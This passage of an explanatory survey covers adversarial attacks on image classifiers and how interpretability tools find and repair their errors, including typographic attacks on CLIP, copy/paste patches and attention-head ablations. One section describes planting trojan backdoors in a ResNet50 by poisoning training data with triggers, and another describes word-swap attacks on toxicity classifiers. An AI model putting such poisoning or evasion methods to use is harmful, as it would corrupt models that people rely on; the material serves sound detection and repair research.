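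For deep networks, transfer could provide a clearer test if researchers found networks that had learned the same patterns but arranged them differently. Stevinson and colleagues may have found such networks. They took a vision transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures and trained it on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck, and the classes ended up in a different order each time. Attacks should seldom transfer between these networks if overlap between class directions controls transfer, but should transfer about as well as usual if shared patterns in the photographs control it.

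Retraining could also separate the explanations, but only with a more selective attack. In the frog example, the extra bird evidence helps the attack only because of how one network arranged its directions. A new network that learned to treat bird evidence as a sign of a frog would do worse on normal inputs, whereas learning a non-robust feature of frogs would help it. Networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' shifted set did learn to classify normal images, which favours non-robust features. But Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could produce the same result, because an attack made of interfering features also contains some useful ones. The frog attack, for example, also raises the frog evidence a little. Researchers would need to build a shifted set from the interfering features alone and test whether a network trained on it could still classify normal images.

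The most direct test would be to change the amount of superposition throughout a real network while keeping its data and accuracy the same. If interference is the main cause, robustness should rise as features overlap less. It should hardly change if the main cause is non-robust features, because the network would still depend on patterns that an attacker can reverse.

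## Looking inside a network to find its errors

A successful attack proves that a network errs on one input, but usually reveals little about which other inputs the network gets wrong. Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can understand, what the parts of a trained network compute. If researchers could read a network like a short written rule, they could predict its errors on inputs nobody has tried.

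Plausible explanations of a network are easy to produce but hard to check. The most convincing check is to use the explanation to predict an input that the network will get wrong, then run the network on that input. Several groups have made such predictions successfully.

### The baseball that turned a whale into a shark

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped what the layers of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, respond to. They made each map, or activation atlas, as follows:

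1. Run a million training images through the network. For each image, record one layer's activations at one random position, which gives a list of, for example, 512 numbers.
2. Arrange the million lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. For each cell, use gradient steps to create a picture that produces activations like the cell's average. This technique is known as feature visualisation.
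5. Estimate how much the activations in each cell raise or lower the score of each class.

In step 5, they multiplied each activation by the rate at which the class's score rises with it, then added the products. This estimate is h·∇ₕs, where h is the list of activations and s is the score.

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues sorted the activations by how much more each supported one class than the other. When they compared "great white shark" with "grey whale", one picture on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball, and the same activations strongly supported "baseball". They concluded that the network used one detector for both the stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should make the network classify it as "great white shark".

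As predicted, adding a small baseball to the picture changed the network's top answer to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". A shared detector can explain both changes. Suppose the original photograph scores 10 for whale, 8 for shark and 2 for baseball, and each unit of stitching adds 3 to the shark score and 7 to the baseball score. One unit gives scores of 10, 11 and 9, so shark wins. Two units give 10, 14 and 16, so baseball wins.

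For each comparison, Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the label to the one the researchers had predicted in about two in five images, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the real patches weren't working just by covering part of the object.

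The size of the effect also roughly matched the atlas. In the atlas, noodles supported "wok" over "frying pan" only moderately, and adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan had a weaker effect than the baseball. But Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and they warned that many comparisons yield no working patch. Patches made by gradient search are far more reliable attacks. The baseball is interesting because a person worked out the error from a map of the network, and an ordinary test set is very unlikely to contain a whale next to a baseball.

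### Neurons that respond to written words

OpenAI's CLIP has neurons that respond to a concept both when it is pictured and when it is written. Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined neurons near the end of the image-processing part of four CLIP models. One responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. If CLIP relies on such neurons to recognise objects, writing on a picture should be able to change its answer.

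The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that CLIP labelled a poodle "piggy bank" when the picture had several dollar signs on it. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A handwritten note on a real apple also made CLIP misclassify it. Goh and colleagues called these "typographic attacks". They need only pen and paper. If the explanation is right, many such attacks should work, since an attacker can write the name of almost any class.

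However, the test made CLIP choose a single label, and a picture of an apple with a note saying "iPod" does contain the word "iPod". CLIP may represent both the apple and the note and still choose the wrong label for a task that asks about objects. Its wrong answer therefore doesn't show that it failed to detect the apple.

### Attacks that people can describe

Most adversarial patches look like noise, so people can't learn much from them. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, made patches with an image generator. They altered the generator's internal activations instead of the pixels, which favours recognisable shapes and textures. For a target class y, they looked for the alteration δ that minimises

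average of [ loss(A(x, δ, t, l), y) + R ]

Here A(x, δ, t, l) is a photograph x with the patch δ pasted in at position l after a random transformation t, such as resizing. R is a penalty that discourages fine, noisy patterns. The average covers many photographs, transformations and positions, so the patch can't depend on the details of one photograph.

Patches that made a ResNet50 mistake bees for flies contained brightly coloured balls. The researchers guessed that the network treats a bee with coloured balls as a fly, and looked for a natural object with similar features. They pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee that the network had labelled "bee" with 55% confidence. The network then labelled the picture "fly" with 97% confidence.

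A copy/paste attack inserts one natural image into another to cause an unexpected error. It is a stronger test of the explanation than the synthetic patch, because the patch might work through patterns people can't see, like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Nobody had optimised the traffic light to fool the network, so its visible features probably caused the error.

Casper and colleagues described their copy/paste tests as a proof of concept. They tried up to ten natural patches for most attacks and showed the six of 50 photographs on which the patch had the largest effect. One of their four examples, meant to make the network mistake a traffic light for a fly, failed.

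The researchers printed ten of the best synthetic patches and photographed each beside nine ordinary objects. The network's confidence in the target class averaged 31%, though it varied greatly. Pasting small pictures of the target class itself into photographs gave an average confidence of only 0.24%, so the synthetic patches did much more than add a picture of the target.

### Automating the search for natural patches

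A person had to look at the synthetic patches and think of a traffic light. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, automated this step with a method called SNAFUE:

1. Create ten synthetic patches for a chosen error.
2. Run them through the target network and record the activations in its second-to-last layer.
3. Do the same for 265,457 small natural images.
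4. Keep the 300 natural images with activations most like those of the synthetic patches, leaving out any image for which the target class is among the network's top ten answers.
5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keep the ten that most increase confidence in the target class.

The researchers knew of nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks, and SNAFUE found working patches for all of them. It also found new attacks, such as pictures of cats that make the network classify a photocopier as a printer. In a larger test, the researchers paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 natural patches they found, 6.9% caused the intended error at least half the time.

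Patches cut from pictures of the target class did better, at 10.4%, but SNAFUE's patches can reveal less obvious associations. Errors between unrelated classes were much harder to cause. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time.

### Can people find a planted flaw?

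The errors a method finds don't show how often it misses one, because nobody has a complete list of an ordinary network's errors. Casper and colleagues therefore planted 12 known flaws, called trojans, in a ResNet50. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong label when the input contains a trigger.

| Trigger | Works on any image | Works on one class only |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the image | Smiley → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross | Green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose |
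| A style applied to the whole image | Jaguar → vizsla, a breed of dog; elephant skin → ice cream | Jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin monkey |
| An object already in the photograph | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → mobile phone; donut → spoonbill | None |

To plant the flaws, they trained the network for two more passes through ImageNet. For each pasted picture or style, they altered and relabelled one training image in 3,000. For each object, they relabelled about one training image in 1,500, choosing images that already contained the object. The pasted pictures and styles fooled the network at least 80% of the time, and all but one of the objects at least 40% of the time. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, so an ordinary test score would be unlikely to reveal the flaws.

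The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods, which score each pixel in an image by its influence on the network's answer. These methods had an advantage because the researchers gave them images that already contained the trigger, a pasted picture. A good map of these scores should highlight that picture, so the researchers measured the correlation between each map and the picture's true position. They compared the results with those of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without using the network.

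Only one of the 16 methods, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector. It covers one part of the image at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. These results come from 100 images on each of two networks.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine feature-synthesis methods, which create or select images that produce a chosen answer and don't need examples of the trigger. Seven came from earlier work, including feature visualisation and their own feature-level attacks. The other two, including SNAFUE, were new. For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

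No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average. The best methods included the feature-level attacks, SNAFUE, and one form of feature visualisation applied to the output for the wrong label. Visualising neurons inside the network worked less well than visualising that output. People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods, because different methods worked on different trojans. No method was generally successful with the style triggers.

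Real errors could be harder to find than these planted ones. Planting a flaw tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong label, and the survey gave people a short list that included the right answer. The methods also received the wrong label in advance, and the original class if the trojan worked on only one. Without that information, a developer would have 1,000 possible wrong labels to investigate, or 999,000 pairs of original and wrong classes. But 12 trojans and one kind of survey are a small test, and Casper and colleagues cautioned that a method could fail it and still be useful.

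### What a dataset can hide

Casper and colleagues argue that a tool for explaining a network's behaviour on a dataset can't reveal errors caused by features missing from that dataset. If the dataset contains those features, a developer may learn just as much by running the network on the images that have them and checking the answers. Synthesis methods can at least create features that nobody has collected.

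The baseball example shows that this argument applies more to individual features than to combinations of features. Carter and colleagues made their atlas entirely from training images, yet they used it to find an error on an unusual combination. The images had to include baseballs and sharks, but they didn't have to show a baseball next to a whale. However, an atlas made from images without smileys would probably not reveal that a smiley makes the network answer "bullfrog". SNAFUE has a similar limit, because it can only choose natural patches from the collection it searches.

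### Predicting errors from active features

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features, which can be searched for signs of error as the network runs. In *FailSAE* (September 2026), Ma, Liu and Zhu trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on CLIP's image-processing layers. For each image, they averaged each feature across the whole picture and kept the 300 strongest. A small network then used these to predict whether CLIP's label was correct.

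Ma and colleagues first trained the autoencoder to reproduce CLIP's activations, then trained the small network to predict errors, and finally adjusted both together. Their examples of errors came from ordinary images, images with blur, noise or other corruptions, and images altered by PGD or an adversarial patch.

The table compares FailSAE with four earlier methods. ORCA-B and ORCA-R use concepts chosen by people, while SSL and SuperMentor learn to predict errors without naming any concepts. The score is the percentage chance that a method ranks a random correct answer as more reliable than a random wrong one, so guessing would score 50.

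| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA-B | 85.2 | 74.8 | 59.3 |
| ORCA-R | 85.3 | 77.3 | 60.5 |
| SSL | 87.1 | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| SuperMentor | 91.7 | 80.6 | 77.6 |
| FailSAE without the last training stage | 82.1 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| FailSAE | 93.9 | 85.6 | 81.4 |

FailSAE had the best score on all three datasets, but without the last training stage it did worse than SuperMentor on all of them. The features from ordinary autoencoder training were therefore not enough to beat a good predictor that does not identify concepts. Ma and colleagues had to adjust the features using examples of errors. Even the full method made many mistakes on ImageNet, where its false-positive rate was 64.6% at a 95% true-positive rate, compared with 70.4% for SuperMentor.

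The active features also tend to be less class-specific when CLIP makes a mistake. Among the 1,000 most frequently active features, Ma and colleagues counted 703 that were specific to particular classes for correct answers, 586 for errors on ordinary images, 616 for errors on corrupted images and 627 for errors on attacked images. The rest responded to several classes or to an image's style. This is a correlation, so the loss of class-specific features could cause the error or just be a sign that the image is hard to recognise.

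Many of the features are still hard to name. Ma and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated each of 2,458 features and found a consistent class concept for 25.5% of them, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary autoencoder.

Developers also can't use FailSAE to find out in advance which images CLIP will get wrong, because it needs the image as input. The researchers made the test errors from different images than the training errors but with the same corruptions and kinds of attack, so the scores don't show how well FailSAE would detect a new kind of error.

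### Concepts that image generators miss

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of failure. An image generator may produce convincing pictures but leave out things that the captions ask for. They took 10,000 real captioned images and used four generators to make new pictures from each caption. They then ran the real and generated pictures through DINOv2, a separate vision model, and used a sparse autoencoder to measure 32,000 concepts in its activations.

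For each concept, they subtracted its average activation in the real images from its average in the generated ones. They converted the difference D into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴰ)

A score of 0.5 means the averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues called a concept "suppressed" if its score was below 0.1 and "exaggerated" if it was above 0.9. A score below 0.1 requires a difference below about −2.2.

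The generators tended to leave out bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and to add too many palm trees and wooden backgrounds. Rare concepts generally had larger discrepancies than common ones. The scores for two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, but the older version's correlations with the other two generators were only 0.41 for PixArt and 0.46 for Kandinsky. Some omissions therefore seem to depend on the generator, and others may come from the training data.

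This method compares the generator's pictures with real ones using another network's features, rather than looking inside the generator. Domino similarly used CLIP to group a classifier's errors. The method can't detect a missing concept that DINOv2 or the autoencoder fails to represent, and 10,000 images may include too few examples of rare concepts. Bohacek and colleagues presented many examples and correlations, but their main results don't compare the method with other ways of finding omissions, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder adds.

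### Maps that barely depend on the network

An attribution map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. The random weights erase what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change.

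For example, the gradient map for a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the pair (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. But some popular methods produced maps that hardly changed when the weights did. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among them. These maps can't help a developer find a network's errors if they look much the same for a network that has learned nothing. Part of the problem is that outlines of objects look sensible to people, even when a method finds them without using what the network has learned.

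*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the test reveals about a method, because the result also depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, maps of a trained network and a random network may both highlight it. The researchers made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test.

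Casper and colleagues' planted pictures provide separate evidence, because the researchers knew which part of the image had caused the error. Guided backpropagation was one of the 15 methods that didn't consistently beat the edge detector, so it may work on simple pictures made for a test and still be a poor guide to errors in photographs.

Researchers still use the random-weights test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new kind of vision transformer change greatly when its weights are randomised. Passing the test shows that a method's maps depend on the weights, but the maps could still highlight the wrong parts of the image.

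### Explanations that change with the input

Attackers can target explanations as well as labels. Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2017 that a tiny change to an image can greatly alter its attribution map without changing the network's answer. This is possible because a network's gradient can change suddenly even where its scores change gradually. Suppose a score is three times the larger of two inputs. Moving from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01) leaves the score at 3.03 but changes the gradient from (3, 0) to (0, 3), so the map attributes the whole score to the first input before the move and to the second after it.

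*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) makes a related criticism of explanations of language models. Researchers often explain a model by studying a simpler stand-in for part of it. The stand-in may be a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which reproduces the output of one of the model's computations from its input. The explanation is only as reliable as the match between the stand-in and the model, and researchers usually check that match on ordinary text.

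Ladner and Althoff reworded sentences while trying to preserve their meaning, then compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. For example, two lists of 20 that share 15 features contain 25 distinct features, so their overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. The table gives the average overlap across layers for sparse autoencoders, using the rewordings that disrupted the features most.

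| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that the lists share about 11 of their 20 features, and 0.13 means about 5. A person who relies on the most active features could therefore reach different conclusions about two sentences with nearly the same meaning.

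The stand-in isn't necessarily wrong, because the model's own computation may have changed too. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the underlying model's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases, and an accurate explanation of the model should change in those cases too.

To separate these possibilities, Ladner and Althoff measured how far the stand-in's output could differ from the model's. They used attacks to find large differences, and a verification program to prove an upper limit on the difference across a whole region around the activations. On GPT-2, the difference was substantial in every layer and tended to grow in later ones. The attacks also found growing differences, so the trend wasn't just a result of the proofs overestimating the difference.

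Training a stand-in to keep the gap small lowered the proven limit by about 90% in one GPT-2 layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. The researchers attributed this mainly to the fragility of GPT-2 itself. They also pointed out that a stand-in can match the model closely and still lack a feature for something the developer needs to detect.

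### Are robust networks easier to read?

If fragile networks produce unstable explanations, adversarial training might make networks easier to understand as well as harder to fool. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust image networks more accurately than those of non-robust ones. But a network with a tidier set of features doesn't necessarily perform a simpler computation.

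In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained a standard version and several adversarial versions from the same starting weights on the same billion pieces of text. For the adversarial versions, a ten-step attack altered the model's internal representation of the text during training.

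The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is "Ann". The standard model was right 99.6% of the time and the most robust one 99.4%, so any difference in their internal workings wasn't due to a difference in ability.

The robust model looked simpler by both measures based on autoencoders. Its reconstruction error was 2.65% lower, and 1,196 features were active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 in the standard model. Elimadi then measured the size of each model's circuit, the set of internal connections needed to reproduce its behaviour. The test keeps the k most important connections as they are and gives all the others the values they would have if the names in the sentence were swapped. The circuit's faithfulness is

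F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(swapped)) / (Y(original) − Y(swapped))

where Y is the score of the correct name minus the score of the wrong one. Suppose Y is 4 for the original sentence, −4 with the names swapped, and 3.2 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then 7.2/8, or 90%.

The table shows the smallest circuit that reached each level of faithfulness, among the sizes Elimadi tested. Each model has 32,491 connections in total.

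| Faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model is no easier to reduce to a small circuit if a rough account of the behaviour is enough, and at 70% faithfulness its circuit is larger than the standard model's. A nearly complete account requires about half of the standard model's connections but only about 6% of the robust model's. Three other robust versions also needed at most 2,000 connections for 95% faithfulness, as did a robust model trained on a different collection of text. The standard counterpart of that last model needed 8,000.

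The result may not hold for other abilities. On a second task, predicting a later year, the robust model performed worse than the standard one, so a smaller circuit could simply reflect weaker performance. GPT-2 Small is also very small by 2026 standards, and 2,000 connections are still a lot for a person to understand. Elimadi measured the size of the circuits but didn't use them to predict new errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether robust training would make a network's remaining errors easier to find.

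## Repairing an error once its cause is known

Once developers know why a network makes an error, they can try to change the network so that it stops. A good repair should pass four tests:

- The network now handles the known error correctly.
- It also handles related inputs correctly, including ones that nobody used to make the repair.
- Its clean accuracy stays about the same.
- It makes no new errors, even in small groups of inputs that hardly affect the average.

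Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) set similar requirements in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, but they combined the last two and added that the repair should be quick to compute.

### Rewriting a rule from one photograph

Developers usually repair a network by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples of the error. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, edited the weights of a single layer instead. They wanted VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van, replaced the road with snow, and ran both versions through the network. Let k be the layer's input at the position of the snow, and v its output at the same position when the road was bare. The edit changes the layer's weights W so that k produces v. For a layer that only multiplies by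 weights, the new weights are

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that u·k = 1. Multiplying W′ by k then gives exactly v. The output for any other input q changes by (v − Wk)(u·q), so the method picks u to make u·q small for the layer's usual inputs.

Suppose the layer has one input for asphalt and one for snow, and passes both on unchanged. Then k is (0, 1), v is (1, 0), and u can be (0, 1). After the edit, snow produces (1, 0), so the later layers receive the signal for asphalt. Asphalt still produces (1, 0). But snow on a ski slope now also produces (1, 0), which could cause new errors.

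The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same police van did not. After the edit, accuracy on 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images. The repair therefore did fairly well on all four tests.

Santurkar and colleagues also edited CLIP so that the written word "iPod" had the same effect as a blank patch. This corrected every error in their test of attacks using that word. Fine-tuning also corrected many of the errors, but it either taught the model to associate the word with the object in the training example or made it worse at recognising real iPods. The edit targeted only the word "iPod", so an attacker could use a different word.

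In a larger test on artificially altered images, such as cars with wooden wheels, Santurkar and colleagues used three examples from one class to edit or fine-tune the network. Editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed. But they chose the layer and other settings using a separate set of altered images, so a developer with only three examples might choose worse settings.

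### Switching off the heads that read text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, tried to stop written words of any kind from misleading CLIP. CLIP's image network divides a picture into patches and collects a summary of the whole picture in an extra position called the class token. Components called attention heads copy information from the patches into the class token. If only a few heads copy text, switching them off should protect the summary. The method works as follows:

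1. Add text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs, and measure how much of each head's attention to the patches falls on the text.
2. Rank the heads by this share.
3. Take the highest-ranked head and set its contribution to the class token to zero.
4. Measure accuracy on ordinary images and on images with the name of a wrong class written on them. If the second figure hasn't improved, switch the head back on.
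5. Continue down the list until clean accuracy would fall by 1 percentage point, or until ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

In ViT-B, the smallest model tested, this switched off 8 of 144 attention heads. The table also shows a simpler defence, in which a separate program finds and blurs text in the image before the image goes to CLIP.

| ViT-B | Ordinary images | Images with a wrong word | Reading words |
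|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4% | 46.9% | 55.5% |
| Eight heads off | 75.0% | 66.8% | 25.0% |
| Original, with text blurred | 74.3% | 68.5% | Not reported |

The wrong word lowered the original model's accuracy by 27 points and the repaired model's by 8, so the repair removed most of the known error. It also worked on attacks that Hufe and colleagues hadn't used to choose the heads. On 180 photographs of objects with handwritten notes, accuracy rose by 31 points to 85%. In a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions, accuracy on one set of images with misleading text rose from 62.1% to 81.4%, with no loss on the unaltered images.

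The repair causes new errors in reading, lowering accuracy on word-recognition tests by 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the test. This may not matter for a model that classifies skin lesions, but it would for one that has to read signs. Hufe and colleagues recommend the repaired models only where misleading text is a greater danger than the inability to read.

Blurring gave higher accuracy on the attacked images for all five sizes of CLIP, and changed accuracy on unattacked images by at most 0.3 points. It requires no knowledge of CLIP's internals, but the text detector has to run on every image. Switching off attention heads adds no work once someone has found which ones to switch off.

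In November 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues, in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found better heads to suppress without using images labelled by class. They trained a sparse network to describe each head's output as a set of features. A feature that detects text responds to images with little in common except writing, whereas one that detects cats responds to images that look alike. Suppressing the heads with mostly text features raised average accuracy across five CLIP models from 45.6% to 82.4% on photographs with handwritten notes, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1 point. Suppressing the heads from *Dyslexify* instead gave 63.7% on the photographs with notes.

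Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong. In the largest model, this cut the loss of clean accuracy from 2.9 points to 0.4. They didn't measure how much either version harms reading, and their main comparison doesn't include blurring.

### Removing a false cue

A network can also learn the wrong rule when a misleading cue always accompanies the right one in its training data. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) used Pythia-70M, a small language model, to train a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender more often than their profession.

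In their repair, called SHIFT, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers. They looked at the text that activated each feature and judged 55 of the features, such as those for language associated with women, irrelevant to the profession. They set those 55 to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the original biographies.

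| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The four groups are male and female professors and male and female nurses. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about 50% of the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the false cue. It did this without any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. The method did depend on features that people could understand. When Marks and colleagues tried it with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them.

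*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) later applied SHIFT to Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model, with a language model judging the features instead of a person. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used SHIFT with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, which raised worst-group accuracy before retraining from 76.0% to 88.5%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer features and less computing time than SHIFT.

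If developers can collect balanced examples, they can repair the classifier without looking at its features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, an image dataset whose training set shows 95% of waterbirds against water and 95% of land birds against land. They replaced only the last layer of a trained network, training the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%.

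Retraining the last layer works because the network had already learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. Even a network that had never seen a waterbird on land during training scored 94% on its worst group when tested on plain grey backgrounds. The retraining takes minutes, but someone has to know that the background is misleading and label enough examples to balance the backgrounds.

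With each group weighted by its share of the training data, the repair lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some loss is unavoidable with that weighting, because the background predicts the bird in 95% of cases. For recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the repair raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 91.3%.

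New errors can be more serious in medicine. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the method on pictures of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
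| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added to the picture | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The repaired network missed far fewer cancers, but its false alarm rate on benign lesions without a patch rose from about 6% to 22%. Using heatmaps, which they acknowledged may be inaccurate, Le and colleagues also found units that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can change how much weight such a unit gets, but it can't separate the two signals.

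### Heads that detect abusive comments

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tried switching off attention heads in classifiers that flag abusive, or "toxic", comments. They used the language models BERT and RoBERTa, with comments written by people (Jigsaw) and by a language model (ToxiGen). Their attack changed a few words in a comment until the classifier changed its answer, for example turning "your observations" into "your terms" in an insult. They then switched off each head in turn to see which ones the attack relied on.

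The table compares switching off the two most vulnerable heads with two kinds of retraining. Each cell gives accuracy on clean comments, then on attacked ones. Accuracy on attacked comments was close to zero before the repair because the researchers kept only successful attacks.

| Classifier | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Attacked comments added to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
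| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.7%, 66.0% | 95.0%, 42.7% | 88.7%, 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 93.9%, 73.1% | 94.9%, 69.0% | 83.6%, 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 81.4%, 29.1% | 83.2%, 35.0% | 82.9%, 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 85.5%, 29.8% | 86.9%, 38.7% | 86.5%, 58.9% |

Switching off heads worked best on Jigsaw and worst on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's explanation is that the Jigsaw classifiers depend mainly on one head, while the ToxiGen classifiers depend on many.

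A simpler possible explanation for the Jigsaw result is that the repair worked largely by making BERT less likely to label any comment toxic. Only 583 of the 7,400 attacked Jigsaw comments were toxic. The attack succeeded on 5,026 comments, so at least 4,443 of those, or 88%, were harmless comments that BERT now labeled toxic. A classifier that labeled every comment harmless would get all of these right. Switching off BERT's most vulnerable head recovered 50.5 points of accuracy on the attacked comments, and switching off five heads recovered 84.9. About half of the ToxiGen comments were toxic, so labeling fewer comments toxic would help much less there.

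Furniturewala and Zubiaga's own tests support this reading. With RoBERTa on Jigsaw, the repair lowered clean accuracy by 1.67 points when 10% of the comments were toxic, but by 36.88 points when 90% were. The small loss in the table comes from a test set in which few comments were toxic. The benefit also varied by group, ranging on ToxiGen from 9.8 points for attacked comments about Chinese people to 43.2 points for those about Native Americans.

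### Repairs with a guarantee

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method guarantees the right answer on every input in a stated list, and needs no explanation of why the network got them wrong. The main obstacle is that changing a weight can switch units on or off as well as change the values they pass on, which makes the output hard to predict. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore make two copies of the network. One copy determines which units are on and never changes. The other computes the values, and the repair changes one of its layers. The output then depends linearly on the changes to that layer's weights, so standard software can find the smallest changes that correct every listed input, or prove that no change to that layer will.

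In their small example, a network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair should bring the first output between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. If a, b and c are the changes to three of the weights, the new outputs are

- −0.5 − 0.5a for the input 0.5
- −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c for the input 1.5

The solution with the smallest sum of absolute changes is a = 0.6, b = 1.133 and c = 0. The outputs become −0.8 and −0.2, just inside the required ranges.

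The researchers then repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier, on 752 photographs from ImageNet-A. Accuracy on these rose from 18.6% to 100%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 points when they repaired the most suitable layer. Fine-tuning also reached 100%, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 13.4 to 15.4 points and took at least nine times as long. Because the photographs had no common cause of error, the researchers couldn't test whether the repair helped with related images.

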